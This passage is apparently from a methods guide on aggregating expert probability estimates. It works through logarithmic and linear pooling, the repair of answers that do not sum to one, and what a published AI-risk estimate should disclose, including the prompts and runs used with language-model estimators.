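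In the logarithmic pool of the detailed answers, the geometric mean for each pathway is √(0.24 × 0.04) = 0.098. The two pathways sum to 0.196, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.196/(0.196 + 0.72) = 0.214.

| | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: direct totals | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| B: sums of the detailed answers | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| C: detailed answers | 0.214 | 0.280 |
| Elicitation shift (B − A) | +0.080 | +0.080 |
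| Pooling shift (C − B) | −0.066 | 0 |
| Net change (C − A) | +0.014 | +0.080 |

Both experts' totals rose by 40% after the split, but the logarithmic pool rose only from 0.20 to 0.214 because the experts disagreed about the pathways. The pooled figures alone could therefore suggest that the split hardly mattered. If the regulator's threshold were 0.25, only the linear pool would exceed it after the split.

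The sizes of the two shifts depend partly on the order of the calculation. If we first keep each expert's total at 0.20 and apply only the new division between the pathways, the logarithmic pool falls to 0.149, a pooling shift of −0.051. Raising the totals to 0.28 then adds 0.065, so the net change is still 0.014. For a logarithmic pool, we can avoid this dependence on order by expressing the shifts as changes in odds. In either order, the elicitation shift multiplies the odds of harm by 1.56 and the affinity multiplies them by 0.70, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.09.

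If the weights had also changed, say to 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithmic pool of the detailed answers would be 0.257 instead of 0.214.

The reviewer can also use the answers to narrow down the cause of the elicitation shift. Overlapping pathways can't explain it here, because each expert gives one pathway alone 0.24, more than the 0.20 they gave for harm as a whole.

A pull towards equal shares can't explain most of it either. On a three-entry list, the simple formula adds λ/3 to every answer, and each expert gave one pathway only 0.04, so λ is at most 0.12. Going from two entries to three raises harm's equal share from 1/2 to 2/3, which adds at most 0.12 × 1/6 = 0.02 if the pull is equally strong on both lists. The other 0.06 must have another cause. Perhaps the detailed question reminded the experts of possibilities they had overlooked, in which case they may want to revise their direct answers.

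### Experts whose answers do not sum to one

In the example, each expert lowered the probability of no harm to 0.72. An expert might instead leave it at 0.80, so the three answers sum to 1.08. The analyst then has to adjust the answers to sum to 1, and the choice of method alone can change the pooled figure.

In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, repairing a set of probabilities means replacing it with the nearest set that sums to one. Which set is nearest depends on how we measure distance. With squared distance, we shift every probability by the same amount. With the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, we multiply every probability by the same factor.

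In one of the paper's examples, an epidemiologist gives a probability of 0.5 that the next flu pandemic comes in 2019 and 0.1 that it doesn't. A second epidemiologist gives 0.2 and 0.6. The first expert has a weight of 0.4 and the second has a weight of 0.6. The table shows the pooled probability of a 2019 pandemic when the analyst repairs each expert's answers before pooling, and when the analyst pools them first and repairs the result.

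| Pooling rule | Repair | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Add the same amount | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Multiply by the same factor | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Logarithmic | Add the same amount | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Logarithmic | Multiply by the same factor | 0.496 | 0.496 |

The order doesn't matter if the analyst pairs the linear pool with adding or the logarithmic pool with multiplying. The paper argues for such pairs because we often have no good reason to prefer one order, so the order shouldn't affect the answer. This argument applies equally to both pairs.

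The paper also cites a result in favour of repair, which is that repaired probabilities are closer to the truth whatever happens, if we measure distance appropriately. The first epidemiologist's repaired answers are 0.7 and 0.3. If the pandemic comes in 2019, their squared distance from the truth is 0.18, compared with 0.26 before repair. If it doesn't, the distance is 0.98 instead of 1.06. But the result compares repaired answers only with the inconsistent ones they replace, so we can't use it to tell which answer is right when an expert says 0.20 directly and 0.28 in detail.

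For our two experts, the answers with no harm at 0.80 give four different results:

| Repair before pooling | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply by the same factor | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Subtract the same amount | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Subtraction lowers the logarithmic pool so much because it takes 0.027 from each answer, leaving only 0.013 of the smaller pathway's 0.04. If the smaller pathway had started at 0.02, subtraction would have reduced both it and the logarithmic pool's figure for harm to zero.

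The logarithmic pool can also make inconsistent answers harder to notice, because it always rescales the pooled probabilities to sum to one. A linear pool of the same unrepaired answers sums to 1.08, so the reviewer can see that something is wrong.

An analyst could also extend the squared-distance method to the direct answer. If the answers are harm 0.20, misuse 0.24, loss of control 0.04 and no harm 0.80, the nearest consistent set gives harm a probability of 0.216. This is only a compromise between conflicting answers, so when the experts are still available, it is better to show them the conflict and ask which numbers they want to change. The analyst should keep the original answers, since the reviewer can't measure the elicitation shift without them.

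### What a published estimate must disclose

For this check, a reviewer needs to know which answers came from the same expert, because the average answers for each pathway are not enough. In our example, the average is 0.14 for both misuse and loss of control. Two experts who both gave 0.14 for each pathway would produce the same averages, but their logarithmic pool would be 0.28 instead of 0.214.

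A published estimate should therefore include:

- each expert's original answers at both levels, under a code that stays the same across questions and rounds
- the exact wording of the questions, the list of events and the order in which the experts saw them
- the dates of the rounds and anything the team showed the experts between them
- the weights, the pooling rule and the list on which the analyst applied it
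- any changes to the answers before pooling, including repairs, replaced zeros and filled gaps
- the code or a worked calculation that reproduces the final figure.

If experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, the team also needs to publish the distribution it fitted to each range. Even a consistent expert's medians for misuse and loss of control may not add up to their median for harm. The means do add up when the pathways are mutually exclusive, so the reviewer should use means.

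For a language-model estimator, the equivalent record includes the model version, the full prompts, the settings, every run and whether the runs shared a conversation. Murray and colleagues describe the personas they gave their simulated experts and said they would publish the code and prompts. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They hope that publishing numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, though individual answers would help more with this than pooled ones.

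In a small panel, readers may be able to tell who gave a set of answers even without a name. In that case, the team can let an independent reviewer see the individual answers in confidence and publish A, B and C for both pooling rules. If the team never asked for direct totals, the reviewer can still find the pooling shift by calculating B and C, but finding the elicitation shift requires going back to the experts.
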